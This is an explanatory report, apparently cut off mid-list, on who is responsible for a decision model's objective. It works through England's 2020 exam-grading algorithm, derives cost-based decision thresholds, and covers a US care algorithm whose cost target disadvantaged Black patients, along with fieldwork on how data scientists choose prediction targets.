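# Who is responsible for the objective of a decision model, and when people should override one that fits the past

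## England's exam grades in 2020 and the terms the two questions need

A decision model is a statistical or machine-learning system whose output determines or informs a decision about a person or a case. Lenders use such models to approve loans, courts use them to help decide who stays in jail before trial, and hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care. The models range from a few pages of arithmetic to neural networks with billions of parameters. People choose each model's goal, and sooner or later someone faces an output that looks wrong for the person it concerns. This raises two questions. Who is responsible for the goal? And when should a person be able to set aside a model that has been accurate on past data?

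The grading of English school exams in 2020 raises both questions. The government cancelled that summer's exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic and asked for grades that would, overall, resemble those of earlier years. The exams regulator, Ofqual, tested eleven approaches and picked one that reproduced past grades well. Pupils received their A level results on 13 August, but those results no longer stood by 17 August. Ministers, officials and statisticians have argued about who was to blame ever since, most recently before the UK Covid-19 Inquiry in 2025. As a result, much of who knew what, and when, is on the record.

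### The instruction

A levels are the exams that English pupils take at 18, and universities make offers that depend on the grades. Pupils take GCSEs two years earlier. Four exam boards set and mark the papers, and Ofqual regulates the boards. *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (Oldroyd, 2025) describes Ofqual as independent of ministers and accountable to Parliament, though the education secretary may direct it to take account of government policy. The statement puts the 2020 totals at about 719,000 A level certificates and 5.2 million GCSE certificates.

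Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that the regulator had advised holding socially distanced exams or, failing that, delaying them, with calculated grades as the third option (House of Commons Education Committee, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, then announced the cancellation of exams without consulting Ofqual further. Oldroyd's department has found no document that shows exactly how the decision came about, but she places it in a gap of under three hours on 18 March.

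The formal direction followed on 31 March. In *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) told Ofqual's chief regulator that pupils should get results based on their teachers' judgements, standardised across schools by a method Ofqual would set. Ofqual was to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Williamson wanted appeals to consider whether the process had used the right data and applied it correctly. Pupils who thought they could do better would be able to sit an exam later. According to Oldroyd, the chief regulator had advised that these arrangements would conflict with Ofqual's statutory objectives, and officials told Williamson he would need to issue a direction. In its reply of 15 April, Ofqual (2020) promised "due regard" to the instruction on the distribution of grades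 and opened a consultation on how to carry it out.

### How the model turned a school's past into a pupil's grade

Teachers sent the exam boards two things for each pupil in each subject: the grade they thought the pupil would most likely have got, and the pupil's place in a rank order. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out what happened next. For A levels the procedure ran like this:

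1. Take the school's results in the subject for the previous three years and work out what share of pupils reached each grade or better.
2. Using national figures that link GCSE results to A level grades, work out how those earlier pupils should have done.
3. Make the same calculation for the 2020 pupils.
4. Shift the school's past distribution by the difference between the two calculations.
5. Hand out the resulting grades down the teachers' rank order, best first.
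6. Give each pupil a notional mark, and adjust the grade boundaries nationally until the overall totals come out as intended.

Steps 1 to 4 fit in a line of algebra. Write c for the share of the school's past pupils at a given grade or above, p for the share that the national figures imply for those same pupils, and q for the share they imply for the 2020 pupils. The school's predicted share is then

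c + r(q − p)

where r is the proportion of pupils whose earlier results are on file. If the new pupils have the same GCSE profile as the old ones, q equals p and the school simply gets its own history back.

FFT Education Datalab's *A level results 2020 how have grades been calculated* (2020) works through one subject at a real school. Over the previous three years, 12.5% of the school's entrants in the subject had got an A*, the top grade, and none had got a U, a fail. The adjustment lowered the A* share by 6.79 percentage points to 5.71% and raised the U share to 2.30%. Each of the 27 pupils counted for 3.70%, so two A*s would have made 7.4%, more than the prediction allowed, and the school got one. The model predicted that 97.7% of the class, or 26.4 pupils, would get an E or better. This was rounded down to 26, so the pupil whom the teachers had ranked last got a U. FFT Education Datalab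 called this rather harsh, given that the model had predicted less than one failing pupil.

In a class of ordinary size, only a pupil's place in the ranking counted directly, not the teachers' grade or the pupil's own GCSE record. Small classes were an exception, as Paulden (2020) explains in *A cutting re-mark*, an article for the Royal Statistical Society's magazine. Teachers' grades stood in classes of up to about five and carried some weight in classes of up to about fifteen. This helped independent schools, because small classes are more common there and teachers' grades tended to be generous. Paulden also found a fault in step 4. Because p and q both come from national figures, a school whose pupils regularly do better than their GCSEs suggest loses part of that advantage when a stronger year arrives. In his hypothetical example, a school whose pupils had always done one grade better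 than expected came out only 0.65 of a grade better.

Paulden describes a sequence of steps that people designed and coded by hand, without machine learning, which makes it easier than usual to see where each choice was made.

### The case for standardising

If Ofqual had accepted the teachers' grades unchanged, the share of A*s would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day.

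Teachers can award too many high grades without any bad faith, as Taylor showed the MPs with some arithmetic. Suppose 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A. The most likely grade for each pupil is an A, so a teacher who follows the instructions gives out 1,000 As. In a real exam, about 200 of those pupils would get a B. Each prediction is the best available, but the total number of As is still too high. A model that has to match the usual total must therefore take an A away from about 200 pupils, without exam results to identify them.

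Unevenness between schools is a better reason to standardise grades than inflation is. Oldroyd quotes Ofqual's finding that some schools with an ordinary spread of results in earlier years had submitted only A*s and As. Accepting those grades would have put pupils at more cautious schools at an unfair disadvantage. Taylor maintained that standardising also reduced the advantage of private schools, with small classes included. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, gave him figures that seemed to contradict this. At grade C and above, the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was 10.42% for pupils from poorer backgrounds and 8.34% for those from richer ones. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's research director, answered that the final grade is what affects a pupil's life, and that final grades across social groups had moved about as little as in other years. Her answer is consistent with Halfon's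 figures if teachers had been more optimistic about poorer pupils.

### Testing on 2019

Ofqual compared its eleven approaches by having each predict the 2019 results from earlier years' data and counting how often the predicted grade matched the real one. The approach it chose was consistently among the most accurate and was the easiest for four exam boards to run in the same way. In 51 of 55 A levels, it predicted the results of more than 90% of pupils to within one grade, leaving out schools with fewer than ten entrants in the subject.

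The problem is in step 5. Nobody had asked teachers to rank their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual used the order in which the pupils had actually finished. George Constantinides of Imperial College London pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the Ofqual interim report* (2020) that this leads to overestimates of accuracy. Tom Haines, a machine-learning lecturer at the University of Bath, said in BBC News' *A-levels* (2020) that Ofqual had selected the algorithm that was "best at cheating". When the true order is known, the only possible error is in how many of each grade a school should receive. In 2020 the teachers' mistakes in ranking were a further source of error. Ofqual conceded that its claim of accuracy comparable with ordinary marking assumed the rank orders were correct.

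The criticism seriously undermines the headline figure. It is a weaker objection to the choice between approaches, since all eleven relied on a rank order to decide which pupil got which grade, and Haines's phrase is probably too strong on that point.

"Within one grade" is also a loose standard for a pupil whose university place depends on one grade. Duong estimates in *How bad were Ofqual's grades* that, compared with grades from exams, an A level biology grade had almost a 35% chance of being wrong in a group of 49 pupils and a 45% chance in a group of 24. Taylor told the MPs that Ofqual had known some candidates would get a grade below what they expected and lose a place because of it.

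### The pupils whom the model would misjudge

Ofqual was particularly worried about errors in the grades of very able pupils at schools with no record of top grades. Its report *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes how its analysts searched for such pupils before results day. They ran one search for pupils whose earlier results set them apart from their classmates, and another for pupils whose teacher-assigned grade did. They added further filters, such as a place at or near the top of the ranking and a calculated grade that differed from the teachers' grade. The first search flagged 0.4% of entries and the second flagged 0.3%. Meadows gave the MPs a figure of about 0.2%.

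With 719,000 A level certificates, 0.4% is roughly 2,900 grades. The figure covers only suspected cases of a single type, so it is not the model's error rate. It leaves out pupils in the middle of a class who received one grade too low.

Ofqual corrected none of these grades in advance, mainly because nobody could know what a flagged pupil would have scored, so there was nothing to check the flags against. The cut-offs in the searches were largely arbitrary, and when analysts read through individual cases, they often could not tell whether the pupil had lost out. Taylor added that Ofqual had "extremely clear" legal advice that adding rules to the model would have meant making arbitrary judgements it could not justify. A fair decision needed someone to look at the pupil, and Ofqual left that to appeals. It was also exploring with the exam boards how to tell flagged pupils on results day that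 they probably had a good case for appeal.

This is a sound argument against changing grades by formula, but a weaker one for having nobody look until the results were out. David Johnston, one of the MPs, asked whether Ofqual had considered getting schools to identify such pupils, as they are used to doing in university references, but Taylor's answer dealt with Ofqual's own searches. Only the school could appeal, although Meadows said that it could use the appeal to argue that it had an exceptional pupil that year. In its review the following spring, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation found that human review of individual results before results day was limited in all four UK nations. It said that concern about large gaps between teachers' grades and final grades was predictable, and thought that checking such cases should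 be part of quality assurance, though it acknowledged how little time the regulators had.

### Four days in August

When the grades came out on 13 August, almost 40% were lower than the teachers had proposed. Ofqual could also truthfully say that 96.4% were the same as the teachers' grade or within one grade of it.

Scotland had already given up its own calculated grades that week, and Williamson had responded by promising English pupils a new right to appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual advised him that it could not be confident of running such appeals validly, since few pupils had sat a full set of mocks under exam conditions. It wrote rules anyway, agreed them with his office, according to Taylor, and published them on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. That evening Williamson telephoned to say that the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at about ten o'clock,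 and Ofqual took the rules down. By Sunday evening it had decided that using the teachers' grades was the only orderly way forward, and the decision was announced on Monday. Each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade.

This was the withdrawal of a whole model, whereas an override is a person's decision to go against the model's recommendation in a particular case. No one was in a position to make such a decision in the days that mattered. The withdrawal also allowed the grade inflation that the direction was meant to prevent, and David Simmonds, an MP on the committee, said he was receiving more complaints about the reversal than about the original A level results.

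### What each side said about blame

Halfon summarised Ofqual's written statement as "Not me, guv". Taylor apologised and accepted Ofqual's share of responsibility, agreeing that decisions about the algorithm had been Ofqual's. But he said that the policy of calculating grades was Williamson's, and that Ofqual could decline a direction only if it directly contradicted Ofqual's legal duties. He said the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would find calculated grades acceptable, and he strongly disagreed that a better algorithm would have helped.

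Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm" at the time. BBC News reported that he told the Covid-19 Inquiry in October 2025 that the algorithm had not worked. Tes' *Williamson admits 'many mistakes' made in DfE Covid response* (2025) reports that Williamson told the same inquiry there had been too much "groupthink" about standardising, and that he did not think people had grasped the unfairness or its scale. Sir Jon Coles, who runs the country's largest chain of academy schools, had testified a week earlier that he warned Williamson of serious unfairness to hundreds of thousands of pupils. Coles remembered Williamson replying that Coles might be right but it was too late. Williamson did not recall saying so.

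There were other warnings. Julie Swan, another Ofqual director, told the House of Commons Education Committee that the regulator's advice of 16 March called fair moderation "challenging, if not impossible". A paper of 1 May told ministers to expect widespread dissatisfaction. A briefing to Downing Street on 7 August named the likely losers, among them outlying pupils and schools that had expected to improve. Oldroyd also says in her statement that ministers and officials recognised from the beginning that a standardisation model could never be completely fair to everybody. So anyone who gave or received these warnings would find it hard to claim they didn't know what kind of harm to expect, though they could more believably claim not to have known its scale. Ofqual put the anomalies at about 0.2%, and a minister who relied on that figure might have expected a manageable number of appeals.

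The Office for Statistics Regulation declined to judge whether any regulator had done well or badly. It credited all the teams with honesty and integrity, and recommended that in future the roles of a model's commissioner, typically a minister, and its developer should be clear. Stian Westlake, chief executive of the Royal Statistical Society, told BBC News that there had been technical failings, but that the balance between grade inflation and unfairness to individuals was a choice about how to build the algorithm, not a statistical problem. The society had offered Ofqual two senior statisticians but refused a non-disclosure agreement that could have silenced them for up to five years.

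### Designer, deployer, overseer

The *designer* is whoever builds the model. In 2020 this was Ofqual, working with about twenty technical experts from the exam boards. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the model to decide about people. The exam boards were the deployers because they ran the calculation and issued the grades, although Ofqual did not let them choose the method. Elsewhere one organisation often fills both roles, as when a bank builds and uses its own credit model.

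The *overseer* is the person who sees the model's output and may accept or change it. Before results day, hardly anyone had this role for an individual pupil. Teachers ranked their pupils but did not see the resulting grades, and Ofqual mostly examined the results in aggregate. An appeal would have given the pupil an overseer, but only after the pupil had received the grade.

Williamson fits none of the three. He commissioned the model, and he had set one part of its goal, the overall spread of grades, before any designer started work. So we can know who built a model and who used it without knowing who is responsible for its goal.

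### Five senses of responsibility

"Responsible" also has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them, drawing on a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The five senses below are the paper's categories plus one addition.

| Sense | Meaning | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | The actor's conduct was a cause of the outcome | The conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome |
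| Role responsibility | The actor's position carries a task or duty | The law, an employer or a moral norm attaches the duty to the position |
| Moral responsibility | The outcome is the actor's own doing, and blame may be fair | The actor caused it, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen it; for blame, the actor also fell short of a duty or of proper care |
| Accountability | The actor must explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences | A parliament, court, employer or regulator has standing to demand the explanation |
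| Liability | The actor must pay compensation or bear a penalty in law | For negligence: a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and the duty covers |

This report adds the institutional sense of accountability. Porter and colleagues use the word for something closer to deserving blame, and in ordinary speech it covers both. But a person can be accountable in the institutional sense without deserving blame. Oldroyd joined the education department in March 2021, months after the grading was over, and she had to explain the department's 2020 decisions to a public inquiry. She caused none of those decisions, and no one could fairly blame her for them.

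The teacher who put a pupil last is in nearly the opposite position. Without that ranking, somebody else would have received the U, so the teacher was a cause of this pupil's U. But Ofqual had asked for a ranking, which meant some pupil had to be last, and the full workings of the model were not published until results day. The teacher had no good way to foresee a fail and little choice about supplying the list, and so had causal responsibility but hardly any moral responsibility. The same is largely true of an exam board employee who ran the calculation exactly as the rules required. She did what her role demanded, even though many people thought the resulting grade indefensible.

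Duties can also be badly assigned. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clear, achievable and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Ofqual's role may not have been achievable or free of such conflict. The law required it to maintain standards and to command public confidence, but the direction made maintaining standards depend on a distribution of grades that put public confidence at risk. A person or body in that position may fail at a duty without deserving all the blame.

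Legal liability doesn't always match blame. A pupil who lost a university place might reasonably blame Ofqual and still lose in court, if the judge held that the regulator owed individual pupils no duty of care. An organisation can also be liable when its managers are not to blame. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs of its staff, so an exam board could owe compensation for a clerk's careless error that no manager made or could have prevented.

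The model itself can be responsible only in the weakest of these senses. Porter and colleagues accept that a machine can be a cause and can have tasks, but not that it can have moral or legal duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise and no legal system treats it as a person. Blaming a "mutant algorithm" therefore does not establish who was to blame.

In these terms, Williamson and Ofqual both helped cause the grades, both had duties, and both have had to account for their actions in public. They disagree only about moral responsibility, which depends on what each could foresee and what each was free to change. Williamson set the target for the overall distribution of grades and left the method to Ofqual, which was free to choose among models but took the target as given. How much of the blame belongs to each choice depends on what a model's goal consists of and which parts of it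 each of them fixed.

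## What the objective of a decision model is and who chooses it

A decision model's objective is what people build and tune it to achieve. It consists of several choices that different people usually make at different times, so no single document or line of code contains all of it.

Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing to the patients who need it most. Managers can state this *purpose* in a sentence, but no hospital database has a column for "need", so someone picks a recorded quantity for the model to predict, such as next year's medical bills. This is the *target variable*. It is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. An engineer then chooses a *loss function*, a formula that measures the error in each prediction, and the training software adjusts the model to make the total error as small as it can. Once the model produces scores, someone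 sets a *threshold*, the score at which a patient gets the offer. *Constraints* apply whatever the scores are, such as a limit of 500 places or a law against using race. Someone also chooses a *measure of success*, such as the accuracy of the predictions or a fall in emergency admissions.

| Layer | Who usually sets it | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Senior managers, ministers or legislators | Almost anyone, though often in vague words |
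| Target variable | The designer's data scientists, with business or clinical staff | The designer, and a deployer that asks; rarely the people the model scores |
| Loss function | An engineer, or the default setting of a software package | The designer's engineers |
| Threshold | The deployer, sometimes by accepting the designer's default | The deployer's staff; the people affected see only the decision |
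| Constraints | Legislators and regulators, the deployer's budget, the designer's choice of inputs | Anyone, for legal rules; insiders, for the rest |
| Measure of success | The designer before a sale, the deployer's managers afterwards | Whoever reads the evaluation |

One exception was in England in 2020, when a minister set a constraint on the overall spread of grades before Ofqual had chosen a method.

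The loss function contains a judgement about which mistakes matter, though few people outside a design team hear of it. The simplest kind, 0-1 loss, adds one for every wrong answer. As *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, this treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. Squared error is a common choice when the target is an amount of money, such as the cost of a patient's care. It counts one error of $10,000 as much as a hundred errors of $1,000, so training favours accuracy on the most expensive patients.

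### From two costs to a threshold

The threshold shows the value judgement most clearly, because a few lines of algebra connect it to how bad each of the two possible mistakes is.

A judge must decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. A model gives the probability p that the defendant will commit a violent crime if released. The judge raises a false alarm by jailing someone who would not have committed a violent crime, and misses by releasing someone who does. Let c_FP be the loss from a false alarm and c_FN the loss from a miss (for "false positive" and "false negative"), and suppose for now that correct decisions have zero loss.

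Detention is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Release is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × c_FN. Detention is therefore the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN). The judge should then detain when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule for decisions with two possible outcomes. The costs need not be money. Elkan's examples include wasted time and the severity of an illness.

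If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, we can weight them 4 and 1, and the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, or 50%. For a defendant with a 30% risk, the first weighting gives detention an expected loss of 0.7 and release 1.2, so the judge should detain. With both weights set to 1, detention stays at 0.7 but release falls to 0.3, so the judge should release the defendant. Two judges could therefore trust the same model completely and still decide this case differently, because they disagree about how bad it is to jail a harmless person. Data on past defendants can't settle that disagreement.

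By the same rule, a threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. In *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014), for example, a threshold of 33% implies that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, and one of 75% implies that a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss. The paper assigns the choice of ratio to the "stakeholders", not the statistician.

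If an organisation never discusses the ratio, its learning method or software supplies a default. Standard learning methods are designed to maximise accuracy, which, as Elkan notes, amounts to a threshold of 50%. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a program for examining trained models in which the cost ratio is 1.0 unless the user changes it. A medical team that left this setting alone would treat an undetected cancer as no worse than a needless follow-up test.

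A better practice is to publish results for several ratios. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) reports results for seven cost ratios for a model that helps decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal order of offers. The ratios were fixed in advance and range from 0.1 to 9, which correspond to thresholds from 91% down to 10%. A reader who prefers a different ratio can look up another row.

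### What the simple rule leaves out

Even a dangerous defendant loses liberty when detained, and the defendant's family and employer lose something too. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) accounts for this by counting the harm of detention every time a judge detains anyone. The risk threshold for detention is then that harm divided by the benefit of preventing the crime. If the benefit is twice the harm, the judge should detain defendants whose risk is 50% or above.

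The two versions agree if the costs are measured consistently. In the example above, the 4 has to be the net cost of a miss, after subtracting the cost of the jail time that a correct detention would have imposed. If instead the crime itself costs 4 and every detention costs 1, the threshold rises from 20% to 25%. Someone whose risk falls between those thresholds would be detained under the first way of counting costs and released under the second.

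American constitutional law permits detention before trial when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty, but it does not specify how much weight to give each. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to compare being the victim of a crime with spending time in jail. The median respondent thought a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault.

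With those values, the threshold for detaining someone for a month to prevent one aggravated assault is 100%. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study of a widely used tool in which the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty such people for a month each to prevent one offence, which would be justified only if that offence were at least forty times as bad as a month in jail. They conclude that no existing tool can identify people who warrant detention.

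Survey answers about imagined jail terms are an unreliable basis for an exact ratio. Many people also feel that a defendant's welfare should count for less than a victim's. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that this intuition is strong, but find it very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence. Still, the survey's ratio would have to be wrong by a very large factor before the 2.5% group came near the threshold.

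Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, addresses a similar question without a survey. Where 2% to 5% of released defendants are arrested for a violent felony, he projects that a "high risk" flag from current tools would be right only 8% to 17% of the time. Courts would detain six to thirteen flagged people for each violent offence prevented, assuming detention does prevent it. Even the 20% threshold from the example would rule out detaining the average flagged person. Pollanen says that whether these numbers are acceptable is a policy judgement, and he recommends telling judges how often the flag is right.

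The consequences of a decision also differ between cases. In Elkan's credit card example, a bank earns 2% on an honest purchase and loses the whole amount on a fraudulent one. It gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing an honest one, because that annoys the customer. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 purchase when the chance of fraud is above about 23%, but a $1,000 purchase when it is above about 4%. Using the same threshold for every purchase would be a mistake, and using the same threshold for every defendant likewise assumes that jail does equal harm to a single parent and to someone with no dependants.

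The best threshold also depends on whose losses count. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the best lending threshold for a bank may not be the best one for society. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, calls decision thresholds "value-laden" and treats how to weigh defendants' claims against other people's as a substantive moral question. It adds that a decision-maker may want to avoid risk, give priority to the worst off or consider what people deserve, none of which the simple rule includes. The formula shows what a chosen threshold commits its user to, but it doesn't replace moral argument.

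### A care programme that predicted cost instead of illness

A sensible threshold is little help if the model predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined a commercial model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type are used to score about 200 million people a year in the United States. Outside researchers can seldom examine how such products work, but this team had the model's inputs, scores and target, as well as data on the patients' later health.

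The sample covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for a programme with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The hospital asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them. The model did not use race as an input. Its target was the patient's total medical costs in the following year.

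At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same offer.

Obermeyer and colleagues then found that the model predicted its own target, cost, well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the cost data made them look healthier than they were. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers to care, including transport, time off work, mistrust of the health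 system and discrimination by doctors.

They simulated the effect on the programme. Starting at the 97th percentile, they swapped healthier White patients above the line for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That simulation used illnesses recorded after the scores were calculated, data that would not have been available to any model in advance. A second set of experiments is closer to what a designer could do. The researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

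| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target and reasonably well on the other two. The Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first row and the last, though a manager comparing the models on predictive performance might have thought the choice hardly mattered. The rise to 26.7% is a more realistic estimate of what a new target could achieve than the often-quoted 46.5%.

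The doctors did not make up the difference either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%.

Cost was a plausible target because the programme existed partly to save money, sicker people tend to cost more, and insurance claims record costs thoroughly. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies had built similar tools. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used models, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Testing a model against the same proxy it was built to predict cannot reveal a problem with that proxy, which helps explain why the fault lasted.

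However, Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that such programmes do not lower costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing health crises, and they raise spending on things like primary care. Predicting avoidable costs would have matched that purpose better. Even a count of illnesses is a proxy, because the hospital wants to know who would benefit most from the programme and assumes that these are the people with the greatest needs.

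After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They continued to work together, without payment, on a better target for a future version of the product.

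### How data teams arrive at a target

Whoever chose "cost" may not have compared it with the alternatives first. Fieldwork suggests that teams often choose their targets in a less orderly way.

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) draw on six months that one of them spent as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company in 2017. Their main case is a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collected details of people with poor credit who wanted to buy a car and sold these "leads" to dealers. The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying.

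Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on defining a good lead as a person whom a particular dealer would finance. To predict that, they needed records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. Credit scores seemed a fair substitute, but CarCorp had them for only about 10% of leads, and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525, that differed between sources. The business analysts then reported, based on market research and word of mouth, that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of being financed. Staff therefore made the target whether a lead's credit score was above 500.

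Each substitution was a reasonable answer to a practical difficulty, but together they changed what the project would do to borrowers. Matching people to dealers would have given most of them some chance of reaching one, while sorting them at 500 might have sent those below the line to nobody, including some whom dealers had financed in the past. Passi and Barocas criticize the team for never openly debating the ethics of either version. They don't claim that matching was clearly fairer, because it would also have repeated whatever prejudices the dealers already had. Managers, analysts and data scientists all helped choose the target, but the account doesn't describe borrowers as taking part. The cost of data and the difficulty of prediction shaped the target more than anybody's moral views did.

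The company never used the model. Around the cut-off, it did little better than chance, and free tax data did not help. The team decided against buying commercial data whose value it could not check beforehand. The company halted the project two months later.

One company is a narrow base, but newer interviews describe much the same way of working in other fields. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, spoke to fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, in late 2023. "Bricolage" means making do with whatever materials are at hand. The interviewees judged a possible target by five criteria:

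- validity, or whether it captures the thing they care about
- predictive performance
- simplicity
- portability to other places and institutions
- the resources it requires

The interviewees were stricter about predictive performance than about validity. Several had a fixed minimum for performance. One would go ahead only if a model scored at least 0.7 on a standard measure of how well it ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They tolerated flaws in validity when the stakes seemed low or a better target would have been expensive. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that this is because performance can be summarized in a single number, whereas validity requires several kinds of evidence.

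One result is *swapping*, in which a data scientist replaces a target that is hard to predict with an easier one. A researcher working on complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it difficult to predict, and switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the blood measurements already in the data. The new target was controversial because the inputs were so close to the outcome that the model might not have been predicting much. The researcher accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, and said it would have mattered more in a clinic. Anyone who later used the model to plan diabetic care would need to know about the swap, and they could not learn of it from an accuracy score.

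Data scientists also combine several outcomes into one target, refine a definition case by case, use an easily obtained measure after checking it against one that is harder to obtain, or borrow a target from earlier work. Borrowing a target caused problems for a team building a tool to grade essays from one to six. The team tuned its model to the measure of agreement most common in the research literature, and the model almost never awarded a six. Students wrote as many as 60 drafts trying to get one, and the team changed the measure.

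The researchers found their interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. Still, several interviewees checked their targets carefully with teachers, doctors or vets, which is evidence against the idea that data scientists ignore validity. A vet and a data scientist went through one definition of animal disease 20 to 30 times.

### Wrong objective, poor data or bad fit

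The fault in the care programme was in its objective. Its cost records were sound and its predictions matched them. People often blame biased data or an inaccurate algorithm when a model's decision looks wrong, but those explanations don't fit this programme, though they may be true of others.

One way to check whether a model has the wrong target is to imagine that it predicts the target perfectly. If acting on those predictions would still defeat the purpose, the target is wrong. With perfect forecasts of medical bills, the health system would still have passed over sick patients on whom it spent little, so more data and better training on the same target could not have fixed the problem.

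This test does not detect a bad threshold. With perfect foresight, every probability is either 0 or 100%, so any threshold in between gives the same decisions. Thresholds matter because forecasts are uncertain, so people can check one by working out how bad it implies a false alarm is relative to a miss, and asking whether anybody would defend that ratio.

Data are poor when the records misrepresent the target or cover the wrong people, even if the target itself is right. One person Guerdan and colleagues interviewed was building a model to flag patients in a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. The model predicted test results accurately, but doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, and the clinic meant to use the model on everyone. The team found no way to solve this problem and dropped the project.

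A badly fitted model misses a pattern that good records would have supported. Corbett-Davies and Goel give an example from COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Taking sex into account would correct the error, and Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. But if a legislature had banned sex as an input, the same error would come from that constraint, which is part of the objective.

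Arrest records are harder to classify, because one could say either that the target is crime and the data are poor, or that the data are accurate and arrest is a bad target. Police do not arrest everyone who commits an offence, and for minor crimes such as drug use they arrest Black people more often than White people who do the same thing. Corbett-Davies and Goel treat this as an error in measuring the outcome. They mention predicting arrests for violent crime as a partial remedy, since researchers believe those records are less distorted. Under either description, the usual tests will not expose the problem, because, as Passi and Barocas point out, if the same mislabelling affects the training and test data, nobody can tell from the results when the model is wrong.

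The type of fault also affects who can correct it. An engineer can often refit a model without asking anyone. Getting better records takes money or the cooperation of whoever holds them, and most of CarCorp's dealers never cooperated. A new target or threshold changes whom the organisation helps, detains or turns away, so that decision belongs to the people in charge of the purpose, and an engineer shouldn't make it alone.

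## When designers are responsible for the objective

Engineers often settle a model's target without consulting the people in charge of its purpose, and a vendor may then sell the same target to hundreds of organisations. The argument for holding the designer responsible has four premises:

1. The designer chose the objective, or the part of it that caused the harm.
2. The designer had a workable alternative.
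3. The designer could have foreseen the harm.
4. The deployer could not readily detect the choice or correct it.

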